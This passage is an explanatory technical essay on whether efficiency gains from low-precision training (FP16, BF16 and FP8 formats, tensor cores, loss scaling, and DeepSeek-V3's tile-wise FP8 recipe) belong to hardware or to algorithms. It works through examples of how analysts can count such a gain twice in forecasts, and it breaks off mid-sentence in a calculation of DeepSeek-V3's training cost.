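# Attributing hardware-specific efficiency gains to algorithms or to hardware

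## Hardware gains, algorithmic gains and gains that need both

The cost of training an AI model to a given level of quality falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Analysts usually attribute such falls to better chips, which do more arithmetic per dollar, and better algorithms, which reduce the arithmetic a model needs to reach the same quality.

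Some gains need both new hardware and new algorithms. For example, a chip maker might add circuits that multiply 8-bit numbers quickly, and researchers might find a way to train in 8-bit numbers without spoiling the model. Together these make training cheaper, but the method saves little without the circuits, and a developer who still trains in 16 bits gets no benefit from them. Pilz and colleagues track chips and algorithms together in one quantity, called compute investment efficiency, so they don't have to attribute such a gain to one or the other. Their example of a mixed advance is the move from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits.

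Forecasters and regulators often want separate rates for hardware and algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts growth in operations per dollar at about 1.3× a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency at about 3× a year, and warns that monitors will have to cover more and more computing power as a result. Multiplying these rates gives about 3.9× a year, which is correct only if each gain is counted in exactly one of them.

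### Number formats and the cost of a bit

A chip stores each value in a fixed number of bits, and the number format defines what each bit means. Floating-point formats divide the bits into three fields. The sign bit marks the number as positive or negative. The exponent bits set its scale, like the power of ten in scientific notation but with base two. The mantissa bits hold the digits. Adding exponent bits widens the range of values a format can represent, while adding mantissa bits narrows the gaps between neighbouring values.

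| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 |

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), written by engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, proposed the two 8-bit layouts in the table. In E4M3, an ordinary number has the value ±2^(E−7) × (1 + M/8), where E is the exponent field and M is the mantissa field. The largest value is 2⁸ × 1.75 = 448, and the next two down are 416 and 384, so 430 rounds to 416. The smallest positive value is 2⁻⁹, about 0.002, so 0.0005 rounds to zero. Integer formats such as INT8 have no exponent field, so their values are evenly spaced, and a separate scale factor fits their range to the data, as *FP8 versus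 INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) explains.

With so little room, software has to manage the range. Before converting a block of numbers to FP8, the training program multiplies the block by a scaling factor that brings its largest value close to 448, then divides the factor out after the matrix multiplication. Overflow rules also vary. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, records that an input of 1,000 becomes 448 under one convention for E4M3 and "not a number" under another, and that the governing standard permits both. A recipe is the set of methods, including scaling factors, overflow rules and decisions about which quantities to keep in more bits, that lets a model train or run in a given format without unacceptable loss of quality. Most training recipes are mixed-precision, meaning they do most of the arithmetic in a low-precision format and keep sensitive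 quantities in a higher-precision one.

This effort makes arithmetic more efficient. To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit combines the signs, adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. Multiplying the mantissas takes the most energy and time, according to *A Survey on Approximate Multiplier Designs for Energy Efficiency* (2023). In the designs that *Jack Unit* (2025) examines, the mantissa multiplier occupies 73.3% of the area of a BF16 multiplier and 53.8% of the area of an FP8 one.

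*Karatsuba Matrix Multiplication and its Efficient Custom Hardware Implementations* (2025) uses the approximation that a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. An FP32 multiplier handles 24-bit mantissas and an FP16 multiplier handles 11-bit ones, counting the leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so the rule predicts an area ratio of 576 to 121, or 4.8. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, lists 7,700 square micrometres for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier and 1,640 for a 16-bit one on an older manufacturing process, a ratio of 4.7. Whole chips gain less because multipliers are only part of them. NVIDIA's H100 reaches about 1,000 trillion operations a second in FP16 and about 2,000 trillion in FP8.

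Using fewer bits per number also means moving fewer bytes, and moving data can take far more energy than computing with it. By Dally's figures, fetching one 32-bit word from main memory takes 640 picojoules, against 3.7 for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication. Four 8-bit numbers fit in that word. Unlike the saving in multiplier area, this saving does not require 8-bit arithmetic, because a chip without it can still store and fetch 8-bit numbers and widen them just before use.

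### Tensor cores

Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication, and a tensor core is a hardware unit that does only that, on small matrices in specific number formats. NVIDIA introduced it in 2017 with the V100 processor. Each V100 tensor core multiplies two 4×4 matrices of FP16 numbers and adds a third matrix (D = A × B + C). This takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, which the unit completes in one clock cycle, and it can keep the running sums in FP32. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and a stated peak of 125 trillion operations a second, 12 times the FP32 peak of the previous chip.

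Only part of that speed comes from the smaller format. By Dally's accounting, a processor uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode each instruction, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead. Reported gains from low precision usually include the effects of both the format and the matrix unit. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the H100 runs FP16 on its tensor cores about 15 times as fast as it runs FP32 on its general-purpose units, and cautions that the shorter numbers do not explain all of the difference.

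Tensor cores accept only the number formats their designers built in. On the V100, the software library also required matrix dimensions in multiples of eight and sent anything else to the slower general-purpose units. So only programs adapted to these constraints could reach the chip's peak throughput.

### From dollars to effective compute

FLOP is a count of arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Price-performance is either FLOP/s or FLOP per dollar of hardware. To calculate FLOP per dollar from a purchase price, an analyst has to assume how long the chip will be in use. Epoch AI spreads the price over two years.

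Chips rarely reach their stated peak. Utilization is the share of that peak that a workload achieves. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calculates it as the operations a model requires per second of elapsed time, divided by the vendor's peak FLOP/s. e-science.se's *Are NVIDIA Tensor cores good for HPC?* reports a best measured rate of 83 trillion operations a second on the V100, or 66% of the peak. Epoch AI gives a utilization range of 20% to 70% for machine-learning training. As Lu points out, the vendor's peak depends on the number format, so a developer who moves to 8-bit training and divides by the 8-bit peak may report lower utilization while training faster.

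Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the resources needed to reach a set level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured those resources in FLOP. Chip-hours or dollars can also be used, but they give a different result whenever a recipe changes how many operations a chip performs per second.

Pilz and colleagues supply the chain that links these quantities. Money *i* buys a budget of operations *b*, and the budget yields performance *p*. Write *h* for operations per dollar, so that *b* = *i* × *h*. Now suppose that better algorithms let *b* operations do what *a* × *b* operations would have done in some reference year. Performance then depends on the product *i* × *h* × *a* and on nothing else, and that product is effective compute:

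**effective compute = dollars × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

A run that spends $10 million at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar performs 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since the reference year, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same definition in a 2026 newsletter post on software progress, with spending and FLOP per dollar merged into training compute, but adds that the definition is too simple if an improvement helps large runs more than small ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that any figure for effective compute depends on the performance metric and the model used for comparison, so a multiplier that holds for one test may not hold for another.

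The identity holds only if FLOP per dollar counts the operations that the chips actually perform, in whatever format the run uses, and algorithmic efficiency is also measured in FLOP. Not all published estimates meet this condition, and the problem appears with gains from low precision.

### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers to compare two chips and two training recipes. The old chip has fast 16-bit units only, while the new chip has fast 16-bit and 8-bit units. One recipe is for 16-bit training and the other is for 8-bit training, and both produce models of equal quality. The table gives training speed per dollar of hardware, with the old chip and the 16-bit recipe set to 1.

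| | 16-bit recipe | 8-bit recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1 | 1 |
| New chip | 2 | 3 |

If the run in the top left cell (the 16-bit recipe on the old chip) costs $12 million, training the same model costs $12 million with the 8-bit recipe on the old chip, $6 million with the 16-bit recipe on the new chip, and $4 million with the 8-bit recipe on the new chip.

The 8-bit recipe gives no speedup on the old chip because that chip has to widen the 8-bit numbers and multiply them in 16 bits. Micikevicius and colleagues tested FP8 training this way, converting the numbers to FP8 and back and doing the arithmetic in a 16-bit format. A language model with 22 billion parameters nearly matched ordinary 16-bit training, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 7.24 against 7.21. Training could not run faster, because the chips still did 16-bit multiplications and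 had to do the conversions as well.

On the new chip, the 8-bit recipe raises speed from 2 to 3 rather than 4, even though 8-bit units typically run at twice the 16-bit rate. If matrix multiplication takes two thirds of the running time, halving that part alone cuts the total by one third, which makes the run 1.5 times as fast.

What the recipe is worth therefore depends on the chip. It is worth 1× on the old one and 1.5× on the new one. The chip has two values as well, 2× for a developer who trains in 16 bits and 3× for one who trains in 8. The interaction term is the part of the joint gain that neither delivers alone:

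**interaction term = joint gain ÷ (gain from the chip alone × gain from the recipe alone) = 3 ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.5**

If the two gains had been independent, the new chip with the 8-bit recipe would have scored 2 × 1 = 2, and the interaction term would have been 1. The term can seem to belong to whichever of the two arrived last. If the chip comes first, cost falls by a factor of 2 on its release and by a further factor of 1.5 when researchers publish the recipe. If the recipe comes first, cost stays the same until the chip ships, then falls by a factor of 3. The total reduction is the same in either order, and several formal rules exist for splitting the 1.5 between the chip and the recipe.

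The 1 in the top right cell is a simplification, because number formats with fewer bits reduce memory traffic on any chip. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which practitioners get a small but meaningful benefit as soon as they try a shorter format, and a larger one after chip makers adapt the hardware to it. If the 8-bit recipe on the old chip scored 1.2, the interaction term would shrink to 3 ÷ (2 × 1.2) = 1.25. The comparison must also hold model performance equal. If the 8-bit recipe needed 10% more training to reach the same performance, the bottom right cell would drop from 3 to about 2.7.

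### Four ways to keep the books

An analyst who has not seen the two-by-two table might estimate the joint gain by multiplying a published hardware factor by a published algorithmic factor. Spending stays constant, so the correct product is 3.

The hardware factor can come from a fixed-format series or a best-format series. A fixed-format series measures every chip in the same number format, and at 16 bits the new chip improves on the old one by a factor of 2. A best-format series measures each chip in the fastest relevant format it supports. The old chip is then measured at 16 bits and the new one at 8 bits, which gives a factor of 3.

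The algorithmic factor depends on which resource is measured. In FLOP, the factor is 1, meaning the 8-bit recipe is no improvement, because the model needs the same number of multiplications and an 8-bit multiplication counts as one operation, just as a 16-bit one does. Lu defends counting operations as if the model ran at uniform precision, whatever the chip does in practice, because otherwise a change in the definition of compute can hide a gain in efficiency. In chip-hours on the new chip, the recipe cuts the requirement by a third, so the factor is 1.5.

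| | Algorithmic factor in FLOP: 1 | Algorithmic factor in chip-hours on the new chip: 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-format hardware factor: 2** | 2 (gain omitted) | 3 (counted once) |
| **Best-format hardware factor: 3** | 3 (counted once) | 4.5 (counted twice) |

For the $12 million run, the analyst who arrives at 2 predicts a cost of $6 million, and the one who arrives at 4.5 predicts $2.7 million. The true cost is $4 million. All four factors are measured correctly, and the errors come only from how the analysts pair them.

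Both ways of counting a gain only once are in use. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a post from about early 2024, splits effective compute into the amount of computing and its efficiency, first in FLOP and then in GPU-hours, which it converts between chips by their 16-bit peaks. A gain from 8-bit training counts toward the amount of computing in the FLOP version and toward efficiency in the GPU-hour version. The post's estimates of progress since GPT-3 therefore differ, at 170× in FLOP and more than 400× in GPU-hours. Multiplying the larger figure by a best-format hardware trend would count the 8-bit gain twice, as in the bottom right cell.

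*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, describes how a company might count the same gain twice. The company buys a chip that supports harsher quantization, which uses fewer bits for the model's numbers. Its staff then improve the training method until the harsher setting does little damage, and the price falls by a factor of 1.3. They record this as 1.3× of algorithmic progress, but the hardware figure already includes the same 1.3× because the chip has a higher peak performance per dollar. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of 1.69×, although the price fell by only 1.3×. The post offers this as a guess about how large claims of algorithmic progress arise, without evidence from any company's accounts.

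In the example, a best-format series based on specification-sheet peaks would give the new chip a value of 4, because its 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak. The product returns to 3 only if the analyst also records that utilization has fallen by a quarter, say from 40% to 30%.

Attributing a gain to the wrong source can distort a forecast even when the total gain is right. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a software gain raises the output of every chip already installed, while a hardware gain comes only with new purchases. The 8-bit recipe doesn't speed up old chips, so a forecaster who counted it as a software gain in such a model would overestimate their output.

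The 1.5 can be credited to hardware, to algorithms, or to the interaction between them rather than to either alone. The case for hardware is that the new circuits made the gain possible. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* treats simpler number representation this way, counting a sixteen-fold gain from it within a thousand-fold rise in the speed of a single chip. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* instead lists mixed-precision training among the algorithmic improvements in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, which fits a view that credits the people who made training work in fewer bits. Crediting the interaction fits the remark in Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* that the gains from 16-bit formats depended on hardware support.

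## Sixteen-bit training and tensor cores

The V100 and a recipe for training on it both appeared in 2017. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Baidu and NVIDIA, showed how to train in FP16 and match the accuracy of FP32, then the usual format. Other teams later timed the recipe on chips with and without tensor cores, so this case has measurements for all four cells of the two-by-two table.

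### Lost gradients, lost updates and their repairs

In each training step, a program runs a batch of data through the model and combines the model's errors into one number, the loss. It then works backward through the layers to compute each weight's gradient, which measures how the loss changes as that weight changes. It moves each weight by its gradient times the learning rate, usually a number well below 1.

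Gradients are often tiny, but the smallest positive number in FP16 is 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything less than half that rounds to zero. NVIDIA's developer guide *Train With Mixed Precision* gives the example of Multibox SSD, an object-detection network. About two thirds of the gradients it passes between layers are zero even in FP32, and converting to FP16 leaves only 5.3% of all these gradients non-zero. Training then diverges, meaning the error grows instead of shrinking.

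Loss scaling keeps these gradients from being lost. The program multiplies the loss by a constant before computing the gradients, and by the chain rule every gradient grows by the same factor. FP16 rounds a gradient of 2⁻²⁶, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, to zero, so the weight gets no correction. With a loss scale of 8, that gradient becomes 2⁻²³, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which FP16 stores exactly. The program then converts it to FP32 and divides by 8 to recover 2⁻²⁶. A scale of 8 is enough for Multibox SSD to match FP32. Narang and colleagues used constants from 8 to about 32,000 on other networks, and many networks needed no scaling.

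If the constant is too large, gradients exceed 65,504, the largest FP16 value, and the resulting infinities would ruin the weights. Later software therefore adjusts the constant during training. In the NVIDIA talk *Mixed Precision Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Case recommends starting at 2²⁴, halving the constant and skipping the update after any overflow, and doubling the constant after 2,000 steps without an overflow.

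A weight update can be lost to rounding even when FP16 can represent its gradient. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 1/1,024 apart, so subtracting 0.0001 from a weight of 1.5 gives 1.5 again. A thousand such updates should bring the weight down to 1.4, but in FP16 it stays at 1.5. The fix is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, apply every update to that copy, and round it to FP16 before each step. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recogniser without master weights, the relative loss in accuracy was 80%, whereas the model trained with master weights matched FP32.

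With the extra copy, weights take up 50% more memory than in FP32 training. But most of the memory in training goes to activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps for the backward pass. These shrink by half, so total memory use roughly halves.

Long sums cause a different problem. A matrix multiplication adds up many products, and when the running total is large, FP16 rounding discards small additions. Above 2,048, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 2 apart, so a program that counts up by ones gets stuck at 2,048 because 2,049 rounds back down. Some networks matched FP32 only when the running sums stayed in FP32. Earlier NVIDIA chips offered only a multiply-and-add that was FP16 throughout, while the V100's tensor cores can multiply in FP16 and accumulate in FP32, so this part of the "algorithmic" recipe is built into the hardware.

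### Accuracy against FP32

Narang and colleagues tried the recipe on image classifiers, object detectors, speech recognisers, translation models, a language model and a face image generator, using the same training settings as the FP32 runs.

| Model | Measure | FP32 | Mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image accuracy | 56.77% | 56.93% |
| ResNet-50 | image accuracy | 75.92% | 76.04% |
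| Faster R-CNN | detection precision | 69.1% | 69.7% |
| Multibox SSD | detection precision | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, English | character error (lower is better) | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| DeepSpeech 2, Mandarin | character error (lower is better) | 15.82 | 15.01 |

The small differences for images are probably noise, since FP32 runs of the translation model with identical settings also differed noticeably from one another. The speech models improved by 5% to 10%, and the paper suggests that 16-bit storage may have acted as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Without loss scaling, the language model matched FP32 for 300,000 iterations and then diverged, which a loss scale of 128 prevented.

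The speech models ran on older chips without tensor cores, where the researchers stored the numbers in FP16 and emulated tensor-core arithmetic. The recipe therefore preserved accuracy on chips that could not run it at full speed. On the V100, they found that individual operations limited by memory or arithmetic ran 2 to 6 times as fast as in FP32. They left the speed of whole training runs to later work.

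### The recipe with and without tensor cores

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Network Performance for Distributed DNN Training on GPU Clusters*, measured whole training steps in all four combinations. They trained ResNet-50 on a chip from Volta, the V100's generation, and on one from Pascal, the previous generation, which has no tensor cores. The table gives images per second on a single chip.

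| | FP32 | Mixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 172 | 223 |
| Volta | 301 | 621 |

The recipe alone gives a 1.30× speedup, and the chip alone gives 1.75×. Together they give 3.61×, so the interaction term is 3.61 ÷ (1.75 × 1.30), or 1.59. These speedups are per chip, not per dollar, but the price of the chips doesn't affect the interaction term. If the Volta chip cost twice as much, the gain per dollar would halve both for the chip alone and for the chip and recipe together, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

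On Pascal the recipe saves memory and bandwidth because every value takes half as many bytes. Jia, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision*, found a similar gain on the P40, another Pascal chip. ResNet-50 went from 172 to 218 images a second (1.27×), with 76.2% accuracy against 76.3% in FP32. They credit faster 16-bit arithmetic as well as smaller transfers between chips. Some chips without tensor cores speed up 16-bit arithmetic. AnandTech lists the P100, the leading Pascal chip, at 21.2 trillion operations a second in FP16, twice its FP32 rate.

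The 1.30 speedup on Pascal may be too low. Sun and colleagues kept the batch size there at 64 images in both formats to make the comparison fair, although mixed precision saved enough memory for 128. If training had run faster with the larger batch, the speedup from mixed precision on Pascal would have been larger and the interaction term smaller.

The interaction term also varies between models. On AlexNet, an older classifier with more than twice as many weights, the recipe gave a speedup of 1.1× on Pascal and 1.3× on Volta, so the term is only 1.14. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak result to the work of converting 60.9 million values to FP16 and back.

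### From an eightfold peak to a threefold gain

NVIDIA (2017) states the V100's peak as 15.7 trillion operations a second in FP32 and 125 trillion on the tensor cores, a ratio of 8. AnandTech lists 30 trillion for FP16 on the general-purpose units, so the shorter format accounts for only about a factor of two and the tensor cores for the other factor of four. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (Markidis, Chien and Laure, 2018) reports that the tensor cores ran large matrix multiplications at seven times the chip's FP32 speed and three times its FP16 speed on the general-purpose units.

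The speedup for whole training runs is smaller. Case reports 2.9× for ResNet-50 on eight V100s and 2.3× for GNMT, Google's translation model, both with the same accuracy as FP32 training. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports 2× to 3×, and *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), from Facebook, reports 2.9×.

Part of the shortfall comes from work that tensor cores can't do. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, a fivefold speedup of the operations that take half the running time makes the whole run only 1.67× as fast. Memory speed is also a limit. The V100 can read 900 billion bytes a second, so a program has to do about 140 operations for each byte it reads to keep the tensor cores busy. Many steps, such as adding two lists of numbers element by element, do far fewer.

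Some published speedups are larger because they include other changes. Case lists a 4.9× speedup for the Facebook translation model with a larger batch and a doubled learning rate, but 2.9× with the batch size unchanged. Tensor cores should not get credit for the full 4.9×, because the extra factor of 1.7 depends on the new learning rate and on freed memory, which Pascal chips also gain even though they lack tensor cores.

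ResNet-50 trained 3.6 times as fast on Volta with the recipe as on Pascal without it, and neither of the obvious hardware series matches that gain. In a fixed-format series at FP32, the V100 improves on the P100 by a factor of 1.5, from 10.6 to 15.7 trillion operations a second. In a best-format series, the factor is 11.8 if the series uses FP32 for the P100 and FP16 on tensor cores for the V100. An analyst who starts from 11.8 has to record a steep fall in utilization to account for the measured 3.6.

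### How BF16 replaced loss scaling

FP16 needs loss scaling because its range is narrow. For example, it rounds a gradient of 2⁻²⁶ to zero. BF16 has the same range as FP32, with a smallest positive normal value of about 10⁻³⁸, so it can represent that gradient without loss scaling.

BF16 began at Google as a compact format for sending weights and activations between machines. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019), from Intel and Facebook, tested it for training models for images, speech, translation and recommendations. The BF16 models matched FP32 results in the same number of iterations, without loss scaling or changed settings. ResNet-50 reached 75.7% accuracy in both formats. The researchers emulated BF16 on FP32 hardware by rounding away the lower 16 bits of each number, so their results are evidence about accuracy, not speed. They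 also expected BF16 circuits to be small. By the square rule for multiplier area, a BF16 multiplier needs about half the area of an FP16 one.

Developers needed new chips to use BF16 at full speed. The V100's tensor cores do not support BF16, and NVIDIA added support with the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, as *Accelerating Drug Discovery in AutoDock-GPU with Tensor Cores* (2024) notes.

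BF16 has a wider range than FP16 but less precision. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 as about 0.008 in BF16 and 0.001 in FP16. A weight of 1.5 therefore stays the same when an update is smaller than about 0.004 in BF16, or about 0.0005 in FP16. This makes master weights more important in BF16. Kalamkar and colleagues kept both master weights and FP32 accumulation, so the new format removed only one of the three repairs, loss scaling. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) reports that standard training done wholly in BF16 does not match the accuracy of FP32.

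Tensor cores and the mixed-precision recipe are complements, since each is worth more with the other, but BF16 hardware and loss scaling are substitutes. Suppose a model diverges in FP16 without loss scaling, and 16-bit training runs three times as fast as FP32. On a chip whose tensor cores support only FP16, loss scaling gives a 3× speedup because the developer would otherwise have to use FP32. On a chip that also supports BF16, the developer gets the same speedup without loss scaling, so adding it gains nothing. The interaction term is 3 ÷ (3 × 3), or one third. An analyst who treated the two as separate 3× advances and multiplied them would report a 9× gain when the true gain is 3×.

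For a developer who already had loss scaling working, BF16 mainly saved work. Kalamkar and colleagues describe the search for a good scale as iterative and laborious, especially for recurrent networks, which process data in sequence. Automatic scaling has since reduced that work. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that enabling automatic scaling usually takes one configuration change or a few lines of code, and proposes returning to FP16 to remove differences between how a model computes in training and in use. So loss scaling is still an option where precision matters more than range.

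### Dating the gain

Developers took years to change formats. In a study published in May 2025, Epoch AI looked for the training format of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A script searched technical reports and code repositories for terms such as "fp16" and passed the surrounding text to the language model GPT-4.1, which assigned each model a format. This method identified a format for 272 models. Checked against 194 labels assigned by hand, it got 8 wrong. FP16 (with mixed precision counted under it) and BF16 each reached half of the models within about three years and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same path, Epoch AI expects it to be standard by about 2028.

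The format is unknown for about two thirds of the models, including many recent, high-profile ones whose developers publish little about training. Epoch AI warns that this may bias the results, because early adopters of a format tend to be near or above the 90th percentile in training compute for their year. The models with unknown formats may well have switched earlier than the others, in which case three years is too long an estimate for the largest runs. Epoch AI found similar trends in a larger set of 570 models, but that set has the same gap because it relies on the same kinds of public documents.

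Software accounts for some of the delay. Narang and colleagues worked with early versions of the libraries and expected speedups over whole training runs to depend on further work on them. By Case's talk in 2019, tools could convert a model to mixed precision automatically, and large speedups were becoming more common with each library release, so the same recipe gave a larger speedup on the same chip than it had in 2017.

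The date of the gain therefore depends on what an analyst wants to measure. Suppose that 16-bit training makes every run twice as fast and that adoption starts with the V100 in 2017. A best-format hardware series shows the whole factor of 2 in that year. Suppose also that half of all runs use 16-bit training by 2020. If all runs are the same size, the total chip time needed has fallen to 0.75 of what it was, an average gain of 1.33×. The average approaches 2× only as the remaining developers switch. The better date is probably 2017 or soon after for a forecast of the largest runs, while 2020 is closer for the field as a whole.

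The lag can also hide double counting. An analyst might multiply the best-format series by an algorithmic series measured in chip-hours, which picks up the gain only as developers adopt the recipe. Between 2018 and 2023, the hardware series shows none of the doubling and the algorithmic series shows most of it, so the product is about right for the average run, and an analyst who checks only those years finds no error. But the hardware series already included the doubling in 2017, when few developers had switched. Between 2016 and 2023, both series include it, so the product is close to 4× although the average run has become only about twice as fast.

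## Eight-bit training in DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic for its language model DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, using 2,048 NVIDIA H800 processors, and released the model in December 2024. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Both belong to the Hopper generation, whose tensor cores multiply FP8 numbers at twice the BF16 rate. The hardware supported FP8 well before developers made much use of it. NVIDIA's software had also supported FP8 training for some time, but Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that no open-source large model had been trained with it before theirs.

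### Why one scale per tensor fails

A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights or activations. The usual FP8 recipe gives each tensor one scaling factor based on its largest value, so a single very large value, or outlier, sets the factor for all the others.

Suppose most values in a tensor are near 0.01, but one is 7,168. To bring 7,168 down to 448, the largest value in E4M3, the program has to divide everything by 16. That turns 0.01 into 0.000625, which E4M3 rounds to zero. A value of 0.02 becomes 0.00125, which rounds up to the smallest positive number in the format and becomes 0.031 when the program undoes the scaling. If the tensor's largest value were 0.028, the program could multiply by 16,000, and 0.01 would become 160, which E4M3 stores exactly.

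Small values lose accuracy before they round to zero. *ZYFA* (2026), a study of FP8 attention on an AMD chip, explains that E4M3 numbers keep all three mantissa bits only down to 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. Smaller numbers keep fewer bits.

E5M2 handles outliers better because it covers 32 powers of two, against 18 for E4M3. But it is less precise, with four steps between 1 and 2 compared with eight for E4M3. Micikevicius and colleagues recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients. They also extended E4M3's range by dropping infinity and most of the bit patterns that usually mark errors, which raised its largest value from 240 to 448.

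They found that one scale for the whole network is sometimes too coarse, and each tensor needs its own. When they converted a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to E4M3, a single setting for the whole network worked as long as they converted only the inputs to matrix multiplications. When they also converted the residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, no single setting was accurate enough, and the standard one raised perplexity from 10.19 to 12.59. Separate scales correct for differences between tensors, but not for an outlier within a tensor.

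### Scaling by tiles and blocks

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a finer method. The model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, by a list of 7,168 numbers called channels. Each run of 128 channels for one token forms a tile with its own scaling factor, and each 128-by-128 block of weights also has its own factor. An outlier among the activations can therefore degrade at most the 127 other values in its tile. A tile's 32-bit factor adds only a quarter of a bit of memory per value.

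The program calculates the scaling factor from the largest value in each tile or block just before converting it, whereas some earlier software estimated the factor from previous training steps. Small groups also made it practical to use E4M3 for gradients, because the values within a group need less range. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), previous FP8 training had used nothing finer than one factor per row, and DeepSeek-V3 was the first known use of E4M3 in the backward pass.

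The shape of the groups matters as well as their size. DeepSeek's engineers tried square blocks for the gradients of activations, which would have avoided regrouping values between the forward and backward passes. A 16-billion-parameter model diverged when they trained it this way on about 300 billion tokens. The engineers suspect that these gradients differ greatly in size from token to token, so one scaling factor for 128 tokens suits few of them.

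The parts of DeepSeek-V3 that stay in BF16 or FP32 include the following: the embedding, which turns tokens into lists of numbers; the output head, which turns the final list into a prediction; normalization, which rescales activations; attention, which lets tokens draw on one another; and the gating that assigns tokens to experts. Experts are the small subnetworks that make up much of a mixture-of-experts model like this one. Each token passes through only a few of them, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token.

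As in 16-bit training, the program keeps master weights in FP32. It also uses FP32 for the weight gradients it adds up over a batch. It stores the optimizer's running averages, which set the size of each update, in BF16.

### Partial sums in FP32

A matrix multiplication sums thousands of products, and Hopper's tensor cores do this with limited precision in FP8. They take 32 products at a time, align them with the largest, and keep about 14 bits of each. Zhao and colleagues say the register for the running total uses a 22-bit format with 13 mantissa bits. Just above 4,096, neighbouring numbers in that format are 0.5 apart, compared with about 0.0005 in FP32, so a large total loses small additions, as it does in FP16. When DeepSeek's engineers multiplied random matrices with 4,096 products in each sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

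To fix this, DeepSeek moves the sums out of the tensor core before they lose much precision. After every 128 products, the program copies the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose units, which add it to a total in FP32. A sum over 7,168 channels takes 56 transfers. The tensor core can keep working during a transfer because one group of threads multiplies while another moves its results. DeepSeek chose 128 as the shortest interval that improved precision significantly without much overhead.

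The same transfer makes the fine scaling practical. Hopper's standard FP8 multiplication accepts only one scaling factor per tensor, so the program has to apply the factors for tiles and blocks elsewhere. The partial sums already pass through the general-purpose units, so multiplying them by the factors there adds little overhead.

### Accuracy against BF16

DeepSeek trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. In both cases the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers normal variation between training runs.

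The evidence for the full model is less direct. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as the larger test model, and Zhao and colleagues explain that exhaustive comparisons at full scale would have cost too much. The full run had no irrecoverable jumps in loss, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. FP8 training was stable at this scale, but a BF16 run might have produced a slightly better model. *To FP8 and Back Again* calls for more rigorous checks of new FP8 recipes, since a recipe may work only with the architectures and settings used to develop it.

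The paper also attributes FP8's slow start to earlier recipes that were not stable enough to save money. Otherwise, it argues, DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own matrix-multiplication code. DeepSeek-V3's success did not make FP8 standard, and five months after the model's release, Epoch AI projected that the format would become the default around 2028.

### The same FLOP in fewer chip-hours

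The full training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, of which pre-training on the 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the full run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

Zhao and colleagues put the work at about 250 billion operations per token, so pre-training took

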